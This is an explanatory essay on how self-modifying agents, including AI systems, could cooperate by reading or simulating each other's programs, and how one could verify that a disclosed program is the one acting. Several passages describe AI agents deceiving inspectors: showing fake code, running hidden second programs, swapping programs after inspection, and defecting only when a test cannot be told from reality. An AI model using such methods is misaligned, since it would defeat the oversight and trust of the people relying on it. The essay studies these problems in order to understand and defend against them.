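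Several of these defences depend on limits that an agent able to redesign itself would not have. A cuckoo finch inherits the appearance of her eggs from her mother alone, so mixing two parents' genes cannot produce new combinations of egg traits. This probably prevents the species from producing the olive-green eggs that some prinias now lay, according to *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race* (2022). A cuckoo finch also cannot look into a nest and then choose how her egg will look. The signatures of prinias, cisticolas and drongos would not protect them against a parasite that could do this and saw their eggs before laying.

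The robots kept revealing a little information because mutation kept restoring the light and selection against it was very weak. An agent that edits itself deliberately could remove the last trace even if it gained almost nothing by doing so. Its observers could likewise redesign themselves to use clues so faint that evolution would not have favoured using them. We can therefore infer little from the balance the robots reached about where such agents would end up.

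Reading people is useful only because they can't change quickly. A student who seems cooperative during a conversation is largely the same person when she makes her choice a few minutes later. This need not be true of an agent that can rewrite itself between the conversation and the choice.

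## Cooperation between agents that read each other's programs

People have to judge each other from signs such as a friendly conversation, but one computer program can read another. A program that controls an agent determines what the agent will do in every situation, including whether the agent will revise itself before acting. Gauthier's agents could not show each other whether they would revise themselves, which is why Parfit and MacIntosh doubted that trust in them would last. When two agents read each other's programs before acting, a deceiver cannot look exactly like an honest agent, because programs that behave differently must have different text.

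### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned this idea into a game. Bill and Rose each write a program to decide whether to hand over their caps, then submit it to a shared computer, which runs both. Each program can read the other's text before it outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

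Suppose Bill and Rose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 4. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though Bill and Rose meet only once. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already described equivalent programs.

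When agents read each other's programs, the signal is the whole program, including the instruction to cooperate, so a mimic can't copy it and still defect, as it could with the signal in Robson's secret handshake.

Tennenholtz also proved that this method can support many other agreements. The two programs can play any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what it could secure while the other was punishing it, which is 2 in the cap game. For example, both players could submit a program under which Rose always cooperates and Bill cooperates 60 percent of the time, with mutual defection if the texts differ. Bill then averages 4.8 and Rose 2.4, which is still better for Rose than the 2 she could get at most by refusing. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it or determine its terms.

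### Why exact copies are fragile

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies. If Rose types one extra space, the two programs defect against each other. They also defect if she writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. Bill could add a list of acceptable variants, but he would have to think of them all in advance, and each variant would also have to accept his longer program.

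Two people who can talk beforehand could simply agree on a program text. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld said in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that this becomes very difficult when people write complicated programs independently and at different times.

Programs that accept less than an exact match can again be fooled by mimics. In an early tournament for programs that could read each other, as Oesterheld recalls it, many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. Because such words are easy to copy, a safer program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

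Running a program is the obvious way to find out what it does. But if Bill's program runs Rose's to see whether it cooperates, and Rose's runs Bill's for the same reason, each run starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues instead studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. They assume that it can search for proofs without limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length, and call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If its system of logic proves only true statements, neither version will cooperate with a program that is going to defect, so no opponent can exploit it.

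Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it proves that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95 percent guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a system of logic that can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. This condition is hard to meet, because no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. For two DUPOCs, let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

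1. The code makes each program cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof of *P* would give both programs what they are looking for. The system can therefore prove, from the code alone, that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
2. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
3. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "If *L* is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose *L* is provable. The proof system can then prove that *L* is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining the two proofs gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and by step 1 such a proof makes them cooperate. So if *L* is provable, both programs cooperate. This is what *L* states, so this reasoning proves *L*. Since *L* is provable,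 both programs cooperate.

This argument needs refinement for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Critch and colleagues mention that even proving that an always-defecting program will defect takes more than ten characters, so a search limited to ten characters finds nothing. Critch had earlier proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches, which guarantees cooperation once the limits are large enough, even if the two programs have different limits.

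Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots don't need identical source code to cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different systems of logic. FairBot therefore avoids most of CliqueBot's fragility.

### Which programs do well against a proof-searcher

The table shows the payoffs four programs would get against each other in the cap game, with the row program's first. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the mirror image of DUPOC. Both can search long proofs.

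| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Always defects** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **DUPOC** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 0 |
| **CUPOD** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 6 | 2, 2 |

Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt. Löb's theorem does not depend on what "cooperate" and "defect" mean, so the argument that leads two DUPOCs to prove their cooperation also leads two CUPODs to prove their defection. Critch and colleagues warn that something similar could happen to institutions such as companies, which can inspect each other's rules and staff. If two institutions cooperate only because neither can predict that the other will defect, they may start defecting once they allow such inspection, so they should adopt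 DUPOC-like policies first.

When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues suspected this but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) for a specific system of logic, in which swapping cooperation and defection turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. One agent can therefore exploit another even when both are fully transparent and neither deceives the other.

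DUPOC rewards agents for being readable as well as cooperative. It defects against an opponent that intends to cooperate if the opponent's code is too tangled for it to analyse. DUPOC thus gives agents the reward for transparency that Gauthier hoped for, but only if they write code that others can verify.

DUPOC also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely exploit them. Such programs help defectors survive, because defectors can exploit them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. Critch and colleagues suggest that programs like it could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, and that defectors would then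 be less likely to survive.

### Whether anyone could find the proofs

The simplest search checks every possible string of characters, so the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs first tried the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Trying a known proof first works when the programs resemble a case somebody has already analysed, but it helps less with an unfamiliar opponent.

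Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem by having agents express their strategies as ordinary source code, which language models read and revise in response to one another. Their method did well in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Partners in such tasks mostly want the same outcome, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform against opponents who would gain by misleading the agents that read their code.

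Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents with accurate beliefs about each other. This is reasonable, but Löb's theorem is about proofs, and nobody has shown that the same argument works for beliefs that are merely accurate.

### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to stop the infinite regress that occurs when two programs simulate each other. Its proposed program cooperates with a small probability without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

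Suppose two such programs meet, and each has a 5 percent chance of cooperating at once whenever it runs. Bill's program will probably simulate Rose's, which will probably simulate Bill's, and so on, until one cooperates at once. This happens after 19 simulations on average, and every program above that one then copies the cooperation.

An unconditional defector averages 2.2 against Oesterheld's program, getting 6 one time in twenty and 2 otherwise, while a cooperator gets 4. In the cap game, cooperating remains the better reply as long as the program's chance of cooperating blindly is below one half. Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. His program averages 1.9 against a defector, slightly less than the 2 that DUPOC gets.

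The two methods also work together, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate if DUPOC does, since it either cooperates blindly or copies DUPOC's action. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, which would make the proof correct. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. Two programmers could therefore choose different methods without talking to each other and still cooperate.

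Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the opponent's code, so it works even when the opponent is a neural network. With more than two agents, however, the number of simulations can grow without end. With three, for example, each simulation starts almost two more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The programs can then support any outcome that gives every player strictly more than the others could force it down to. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact copies can.

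### When simulation has a price

In all these models, reading or running the other program reduces nobody's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so lowers that player's payoff. In one example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. But Bobble could instruct it to take both the savings and the gains, $150,000 in total, and Alice would lose her savings. Without more information, she turns the offer down.

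Bobble then shares enough code for Alice to simulate the assistant for $7,000 and see what it will do. This makes a new equilibrium possible, in which both sides do better than with no deal. Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. When she simulates, she always pays $7,000 and gains $25,000 in 93 percent of cases, for an average of $16,250. She averages the same when she trusts blindly, because losing her savings in 7 percent of cases lowers her average by $7,000. Bobble averages $25,000 whether it cooperates or cheats, since cheating brings $150,000 but succeeds one time in six.

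As in an inspection game, the rate of cheating equals the cost of a check divided by the amount it saves when it exposes a cheat, which here is $7,000 divided by $100,000, or 7%. If a check cost $3,500 instead, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would cheat half as often, and Alice's average gain would rise to about $20,600.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust in one player is the only obstacle to cooperation, a low enough simulation cost makes possible an equilibrium that both players prefer. The players may not reach that equilibrium, however. Alice could still expect Bobble to cheat nearly always and decide not to simulate, and Bobble would then have no reason to behave better.

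One-sided simulation would not help Bill and Rose, because in this model the simulator always takes its best action once it knows what the other side will do. Alice wants to hire an assistant she knows is honest, but Rose would rather keep her cap if she learned that Bill was going to hand his over. To cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side has to be able to read the other and make its own cooperation depend on what it reads.

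Simulation can leave both sides worse off. For example, two partners could start a profitable business, but one would have to protect the profits with a password. If the other could learn the password by simulating how the first would choose it, and then steal the money, the first would refuse to start the business.

### Partial transparency

Agents often have partial knowledge of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be running. A *transparency map* specifies the belief that each actual program produces in the other side. Under full transparency, that belief assigns probability 1 to the actual program, while under no transparency every program produces the same belief.

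Whether partial information supports cooperation depends on what it reveals. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has only the outcomes of the original game's Nash equilibria, leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise.

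If Bill's and Rose's programs both cooperate, Bill can replace his with one that looks the same but defects. Rose's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Bill gets 6 instead of 4. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every outcome in which either player could gain by changing only its own action, so only mutual defection remains in the cap game.

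Agents can therefore reveal a great deal about their programs and gain nothing by it. Rose might learn who wrote Bill's program, how long it is and what it did in a thousand tests, but this doesn't help her if a program that defects against her could have the same author, length and test results. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of tests, where Rose sees only how the program behaves on certain inputs and Bill can deviate on any others. Testing deters him only if his program cannot distinguish the real encounter from a test. Kovařík and colleagues point out that cooperation by simulation requires the same condition, which they expect to become harder to meet as AI agents become more capable.

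### How often agents must recognise a deviation

Detection usually lies somewhere between never and always. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from these papers. Suppose everyone in the cap game runs a program that cooperates with its own kind, and a newcomer runs one that always defects. The others recognise the newcomer's program with probability *s*, in which case they defect and it gets 2. Otherwise they cooperate and it gets 6. Cooperation survives if

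4 ≥ 2*s* + 6(1 − *s*),

that is, if *s* is at least 0.5. If exploiting a cooperator brought 10 instead of 6, *s* would have to be at least 0.75.

False alarms raise the threshold. If honest agents mistake each other for deviators with probability *f*, and defect when they do, each gets an average payoff of 4 − 2*f*, and *s* must be at least 0.5 + *f*/2. This is Gauthier's condition for a population in which nearly everyone is constrained.

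The calculation also assumes that the newcomer always defects. A newcomer that cooperates whenever its deception fails, like Heller and Mohlin's deceivers, would gain at any *s* below 1 unless the ability to deceive reduced its payoff enough to offset the gain.

### Experiments with partly visible programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied how cooperation changes with transparency in a library of eight programs. Four are in the table above, and the other four first simulate how an opponent treats simpler programs, then decide what to do. The payoffs were 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited.

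With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they cooperate with each other 61 percent of the time and average 1.5. In the third, they always defect and get 0. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players use it at least one time in nine in each.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, to see which equilibrium they would reach. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a program resembling tit for tat. The unconditional cooperators earned as much as DUPOC, but defectors could invade a population of only unconditional cooperators.

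The experiments with partial transparency varied the transparency level and the programs' caution. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. Caution is the probability threshold for cooperating. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that the opponent is one it would cooperate with if it were certain of the opponent's identity.

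Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When the signal reflected how programs behave and caution was 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency level of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when the signal reflected similarities in the programs' code. With caution at 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

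The threshold of 0.48 is close to the 0.5 in the illustration only by coincidence, because the payoffs differ and *s* measures something else. Less cautious programs can start cooperating with less information, but they lose DUPOC's protection, because a program that cooperates whenever its opponent is probably safe will sometimes cooperate with a defector.

These results come from eight programs chosen by the researchers, and the exact thresholds would probably change with a different selection. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Duclaux and colleagues assume one answer in their main results. Under the other answer, 95.9 percent of the populations with full transparency still reached full cooperation. High levels of partial transparency also supported it, but there was no longer a single threshold above which it always held.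 They leave open whether more transparency helps in general, because a clearer signal also changes what the programs do.

### The assumption behind all of these results

Every result here assumes that the program an agent reads is the program that will act. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this because it runs the same files that the programs compare. Critch and colleagues assume that each side sees the other's true operating procedures. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party could supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. An agent that could display DUPOC while running something else would have an undetectable deviation whatever program it displayed. If both sides could do this, the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues would apply, and Bill and Rose would again keep their caps.

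## Proving that the disclosed program is the one that acts

Suppose Bill and Rose have no shared computer to run their programs. Each sends the other a file and says it contains the program that will decide what happens to the cap. Together, these two statements form a *mutual transparency claim*. Bill's side combines four claims, and he can make any one of them false while the others remain true.

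1. The file is a true copy of a program Bill uses. This is false if he wrote the file for show, or copied his real program and deleted the line that makes it defect.
2. That program is the one running in this deal. Bill may use it with most people but decide Rose's case himself and type in the answer.
3. It will still be running when the time comes to act. Bill could install a new version an hour after Rose finishes reading.
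4. Nothing else acts for Bill. His program may hand over the cap as promised while a second program, which he started last week, waits to take it back.

A deceiver needs only one of these claims to be false, and will choose the one that others are worst at checking. In the cap game, cooperation survived if agents recognised a defector at least half the time. Suppose Rose would catch a fake file 99 percent of the time, a substituted or replaced program 95 percent of the time, and a second program only 40 percent of the time. Bill starts a second program and averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, more than the 4 he gets by cooperating. He would do the same even if all Rose's other checks were perfect.

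### Telling a true copy from a fake

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level. One reason it gives for optimism is that these agents could copy themselves and let others inspect the copies until satisfied. A reader asked how anyone could tell a true copy from a fake.

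One author agreed that this question was important and that their case for optimism could be overstated. The author knew of no paper on agents reading each other's code that explained how an agent could get enough evidence that the code it received was real. They had assumed that AGIs might solve the practical problems in ways people can't foresee. But AGIs might equally find new ways to deceive each other, and the author was unsure whether attack or defence would gain the advantage as agents became smarter.

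The simplest checks offer little proof that the disclosed program is the one that acts. Rose could ask to read the program directly from the machine Bill's agent uses to talk to her, but that machine might hold an altered copy put there to hide the original. She could ask for a digital signature, which proves that someone with a secret key approved the file. But Bill has the key and can sign a fake, so a signature helps only if someone else controls the key.

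Rose could also test the copy. In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests running the copy on one's own hardware, using it to predict the real agent's responses, and comparing the two over time. This would expose a careless fake, but a deceptive agent can run the honest program too and give its answers until the moment it defects. Another participant hoped to catch such an agent by its timing, because pretending takes slightly more computation than being honest. Rose would need to know very precisely how fast Bill's hardware is, and the participant did not know whether the method could work in general.

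### Whether smarter agents would find it easier

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives several reasons why agents far more capable than people might still be unable to prove their intentions. Early writers on AI safety often imagined elegant designs that any similar agent could read. Developers now mostly train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and the results may be as tangled as brains. People at least share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living in groups. Separately trained AI systems from different developers might have less in common, and could be worse than people at getting others to believe them.

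Capable agents might respond by rebuilding themselves to be more readable, especially if readable agents got better deals. Leskelä therefore considers a future in which early AI systems are poor at committing themselves and later ones are good at it. But a rebuilt agent could have changed something in the world before the inspection, so an inspector who understood every line of the new program would still have to find out what the old one did. An agent could also describe its present intentions truthfully but leave out a process it started earlier that is no longer part of it. Leskelä notes that requiring agents to reveal everything relevant would be impossibly strict, because tiny differences in what two agents know can turn out to matter.

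An agent that is no cleverer overall than another may know one field better and hide its intentions there. For example, if Bill understands computer chips and Rose doesn't, she may read his program correctly and still miss what his hardware does with it.

According to Leskelä, a fundamental question is how the cost of carefully hiding one's intentions compares with the cost of detecting the concealment. In the cap game, for example, a trustworthy swap adds 2 to Rose's payoff, so she will spend at most 2 on checking. Suppose this buys a check that misses Bill's concealment nine times in ten, and that she refuses to deal if she finds anything. Before the cost of hiding, Bill then averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, which is 1.6 more than he would get by swapping honestly, so hiding has to cost him at least 1.6 to keep him honest. If her check misses only six times in ten, a cost of 0.4 is enough.

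Raising the stakes doesn't clearly favour either side. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, Rose could spend 2,000 on checking, but Bill could also spend a thousand times more on hiding. The result would depend on which of them got more for the extra money, which nobody has measured for advanced agents.

### Evidence from hardware and cryptography

An *attestation* is evidence from hardware or cryptography that a particular program produced a particular output. It can come from a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program inside, a short number that in practice no other program shares, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Rose computes the fingerprint of the file Bill sent her. If it matches the signed one, she knows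 that the file is a true copy of the program running in the sealed area. If that program also signs its output, she can tell that an instruction came from it and not from Bill.

She still has to trust the manufacturer and the seal. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) warns that attacks can still extract the keys from such hardware. Anyone with a key could sign the fingerprint of a program that never ran.

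Cryptographic proofs avoid that risk. An ordinary signature shows who holds a key but not what code is running, so a thief with an agent's key can run malicious code under the agent's name. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that includes a fingerprint of the program in the agent's identity. The program runs inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that also produces a mathematical proof that the program with that fingerprint turned certain inputs, some of which can stay secret, into a certain output. Each new proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder steps without breaking the chain.

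On an Apple M1 computer, steps that ran in less than 20 milliseconds took between 15 and 40 seconds to prove, while checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. This suits Rose, since Bill does nearly all the work. But the proofs covered only the code around a language model. The model ran on a company's server, and the proof showed only that its answers came from there.

Proving what a large neural network computed is much harder. Grigor and colleagues estimate that a proof takes roughly 100 to 10,000 times as long as the computation itself, and report a proof time of about 15 seconds for a network with only 61,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Large language models have billions. A group of computers could instead repeat the computation and compare results, but this requires trusting a majority of them and works only if the program gives the same output every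 time. It also takes too much computation for large models.

Grigor and colleagues treat the *host*, whoever controls the machine an agent runs on, as the main adversary. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for money. Their system gives each agent an identity document that lists its language model and tools, with a way to verify what each produced. For a model on a company's server, they recommend a *notarised transcript*. A third party, the notary, takes part in the encrypted connection and signs a record of the exchange without being able to read it. The host can then show which answer the company's server gave.

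This method made the first message of a conversation 16 to 77 percent slower with five commercial models. By the 32nd message, replies took roughly two to eight times as long as usual, because the notary had to process a longer conversation each time. A trading agent built on this method needed 5.8 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for someone who rebalances a portfolio occasionally.

The method assumes that the notary and the company are honest. That seems reasonable if Bill rents his model from a company with no interest in caps. If Bill owns the server, a notarised transcript proves only that the answer came from Bill. The same problem would arise between two advanced AI agents that each ran on their own hardware, so they would need the expensive proofs or the sealed processors instead.

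### Keeping the program in place

An attestation shows Rose what ran at a certain moment. To protect herself against a later replacement, she can require proof at the moment of action. Suppose both caps are in a locked box that accepts an instruction only if an attached proof shows that it came from a program with one of the fingerprints Bill and Rose inspected. Bill can replace his program at any time, but the box will reject the new program's instructions.

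Lin and colleagues' system lets an owner update the program registered under an agent's name, and records the version and the time. This is sensible for software that needs repairs, but it means the box must check the program's fingerprint as well as the agent's name. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would let a host reuse an old proof. Rose can prevent this by sending Bill a new random number and requiring the proof to include it.

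A host can also choose which results to show. Suppose Bill's program cooperates nine times in ten and otherwise defects, and Rose accepted it on those terms. Bill can rerun it until it outputs "defect", which takes ten runs on average, and submit only that result, with a valid proof. He couldn't do this if the program drew its random input from numbers that both sides had fixed in advance, because every run would then give the same result. Usually, this can't be guaranteed for a program that consults a language model on someone else's server.

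### Showing that nothing else is running

A proof of execution shows that a program ran, but not what else ran at the same time. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* proposed addressing this by using up the other side's spare computing power. If Rose knows that Bill's machine can do 100 units of work per second and his program needs 30, she can demand that he also solve puzzles that take the other 70, which would leave nothing for a secret program. The puzzles could involve reversing a certain kind of mathematical function, since solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

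Another participant objected that Bill might have a faster method or use his hardware in a way Rose hasn't thought of. If he can solve the puzzles with 20 percent less work, they take 56 units instead of 70, which frees 14 for whatever he likes. Bill may also own a second machine. Rose would have to know about all his computers, including any that are switched off and set to start on a certain date. The puzzles also can't stop anything that doesn't need a computer, such as a locksmith he has already paid.

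Cryptography applied to the program Bill disclosed therefore can't establish that there are no other agents. Checking for them is much like searching for undeclared weapons, because it requires evidence from outside the program. Records of chip purchases or of a building's electricity use might narrow the search.

### Building a new agent together

Because it is hard to verify an existing agent, two agents could instead build a new one together, each watching the other's work. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared two AI systems to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that merge avoid haggling and enforcing contracts, but managers of the merged company may pursue their own interests. AI systems might avoid that drawback by building a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information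 and assets. They would have to verify the new system only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

A new agent built jointly by both sides has no past in which either could have tampered with it alone. Both know which program they put into it, and both can watch it start. A single agent could prove its own program the same way, by letting the other side watch it being rebuilt from scratch and then handing its assets to the new version.

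Handing over assets creates its own risk, because one side might transfer everything and the other nothing. The design can remove most of this risk. Bill and Rose could build a machine that swaps the caps if it receives both and returns a cap if it receives only one. Bill then gets 4 if he hands over his cap and 2 if he keeps it, so he has no reason to hold back. With larger assets, if only Rose's arrived, the new agent could act exactly as Rose would have acted alone.

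A critic in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* thought that replacing the original agents with a successor serving both sides left the original problem in place, since each side now had to trust the successor instead. Either side might also secretly build a second successor that defects, or fail to shut down its original agent. The reply was that the shared successor would outcompete any agent that either side had secretly built or kept running.

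The critic seems too pessimistic about the first point but right about the second. Watching the successor being built is better than receiving a finished file, though the two sides still have to trust their parts and tools. But joint construction does nothing about assets that a side withholds from the successor. The reply assumes that most of each side's power goes into the successor, which is what they would need to verify. A small hidden reserve could be enough if the successor is easy to sabotage.

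Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group could adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that every member had done so. Dai pointed out that this process might not end up including everyone, because once only two groups were left, there would be no third party to check them.

### Asking a more capable judge

Agents could also build a third party for this purpose. Leskelä describes an arbitrator with far more computing power than the agents it examines and probably no goals besides judging whether their commitments are sincere. It would not punish anyone. If several equally capable agents built it together, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it.

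Nobody knows how much more capable an arbitrator would have to be than the agent it examines. Leskelä notes that people cannot predict a nematode worm's behaviour from the map of its 302 neurons, despite having tens of billions of neurons themselves. The comparison probably makes the task look harder than it is, because that map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, while an arbitrator could see every number in an artificial network. Leskelä expects that the arbitrator would also have to rely on an agent's origins, its past and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. Such evidence could reveal a hidden copy or a device set up earlier, which a proof about the disclosed program cannot do.

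The agents would have to pay for the arbitrator out of what they gain by cooperating. If it cost 1,000 to build and each swap of caps added 4 to the two sides' combined payoff, it would have to enable more than 250 swaps that would not otherwise have happened. It would also have to keep growing as the agents it judged became more capable. The expense might be temporary, though. Leskelä suggests that agents may need an arbitrator mainly during their early dealings, before they have settled the most valuable agreements.

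### Borrowed trust, simple devices and past conduct

Agents may be able to use trust that already exists. In Leskelä's example, A and B can verify each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of their shared history. A and C cannot verify each other directly, but they can make an agreement through B.

Trust weakens along a chain of agents. If each agent passes on a warning about a defector nine times in ten, the warning gets through six links about 53 percent of the time and seven links about 48 percent. In the cap game, 53 percent is enough to deter defection, but 48 percent is not. This assumes that the failures are accidents, but B may be able to charge for vouching for others, and could earn more by vouching for someone it knows is lying.

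An agent could also commit through something simpler than itself. Leskelä mentions the automatic systems that the Soviet Union presumably built to launch a nuclear retaliation from sensor readings alone. An outsider can understand a simple trigger without understanding the government that installed it. But a simple device can't represent a complicated agreement, and a clever agent can arrange the device's surroundings so that it never fires. An agent could instead send a delegate trained in full view for a single negotiation. But a more capable agent would probably still have to carry out the agreement, and the other side would have to trust that agent too.

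Simple devices suit threats better than most other methods, because those methods need help from the agent being convinced. Rose will gladly examine proof that Bill means to hand over his cap, but she can decline to look at proof that he will burn hers unless she pays him. Leskelä infers from this that advanced agents may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion.

Agents can build a record of honest dealing without special technology, but honesty in small deals reveals little about how an agent will act in large ones, as with the patient deceiver in the cap game. Leskelä adds that in a contest for expansion, the stakes may eventually include eliminating a rival. An agent that could do this would have no future dealings with that rival to protect.

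The table sets these methods against the four claims. "Partly" means that the method provides some evidence without settling the matter.

| Method | True copy | Running now | Not replaced later | Nothing else acts | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | Yes | Yes | If each action needs a new attestation | No | The manufacturer and the seal |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Yes | If each action needs a new proof | No | The mathematics and any outside servers |
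| Notarised transcript | Partly | Partly | If each action needs a new transcript | No | The notary and the server |
| Jointly built successor | Yes | Yes | If neither side can alter it alone | Only for assets handed over | The parts, the tools and one's own watching |
| Arbitrator | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | The arbitrator's ability and its builders |
| Network of trust | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Every agent in the chain |
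| Past conduct | No | No | Partly | Partly | That the agent will behave the same at higher stakes |

The gap in the "nothing else acts" column matters more for some deals than for others. If Bill sells Rose a piece of information and the locked box releases it together with her payment, a hidden program can't take the information back. But an agreement to destroy their weapons is worthless if either of them has a hidden program with its own weapon, even if every disclosed program runs exactly as written.

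## What can and cannot be established by inspecting a program

Suppose an attestation has convinced Rose that the file on her screen is the program that will act for Bill, and that nothing else will. She can read every line, but she still has to work out what the program will do, and for some programs no general method can determine this.

### Programs that wait for a puzzle

Bill's program might hand over his cap at noon, then check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and take both caps if it ever finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Rose can therefore understand the whole program and still not know whether it would ever betray her. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a similar program that opens a safe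 instead.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no checker, however sophisticated, can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker always got this right, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "stops". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

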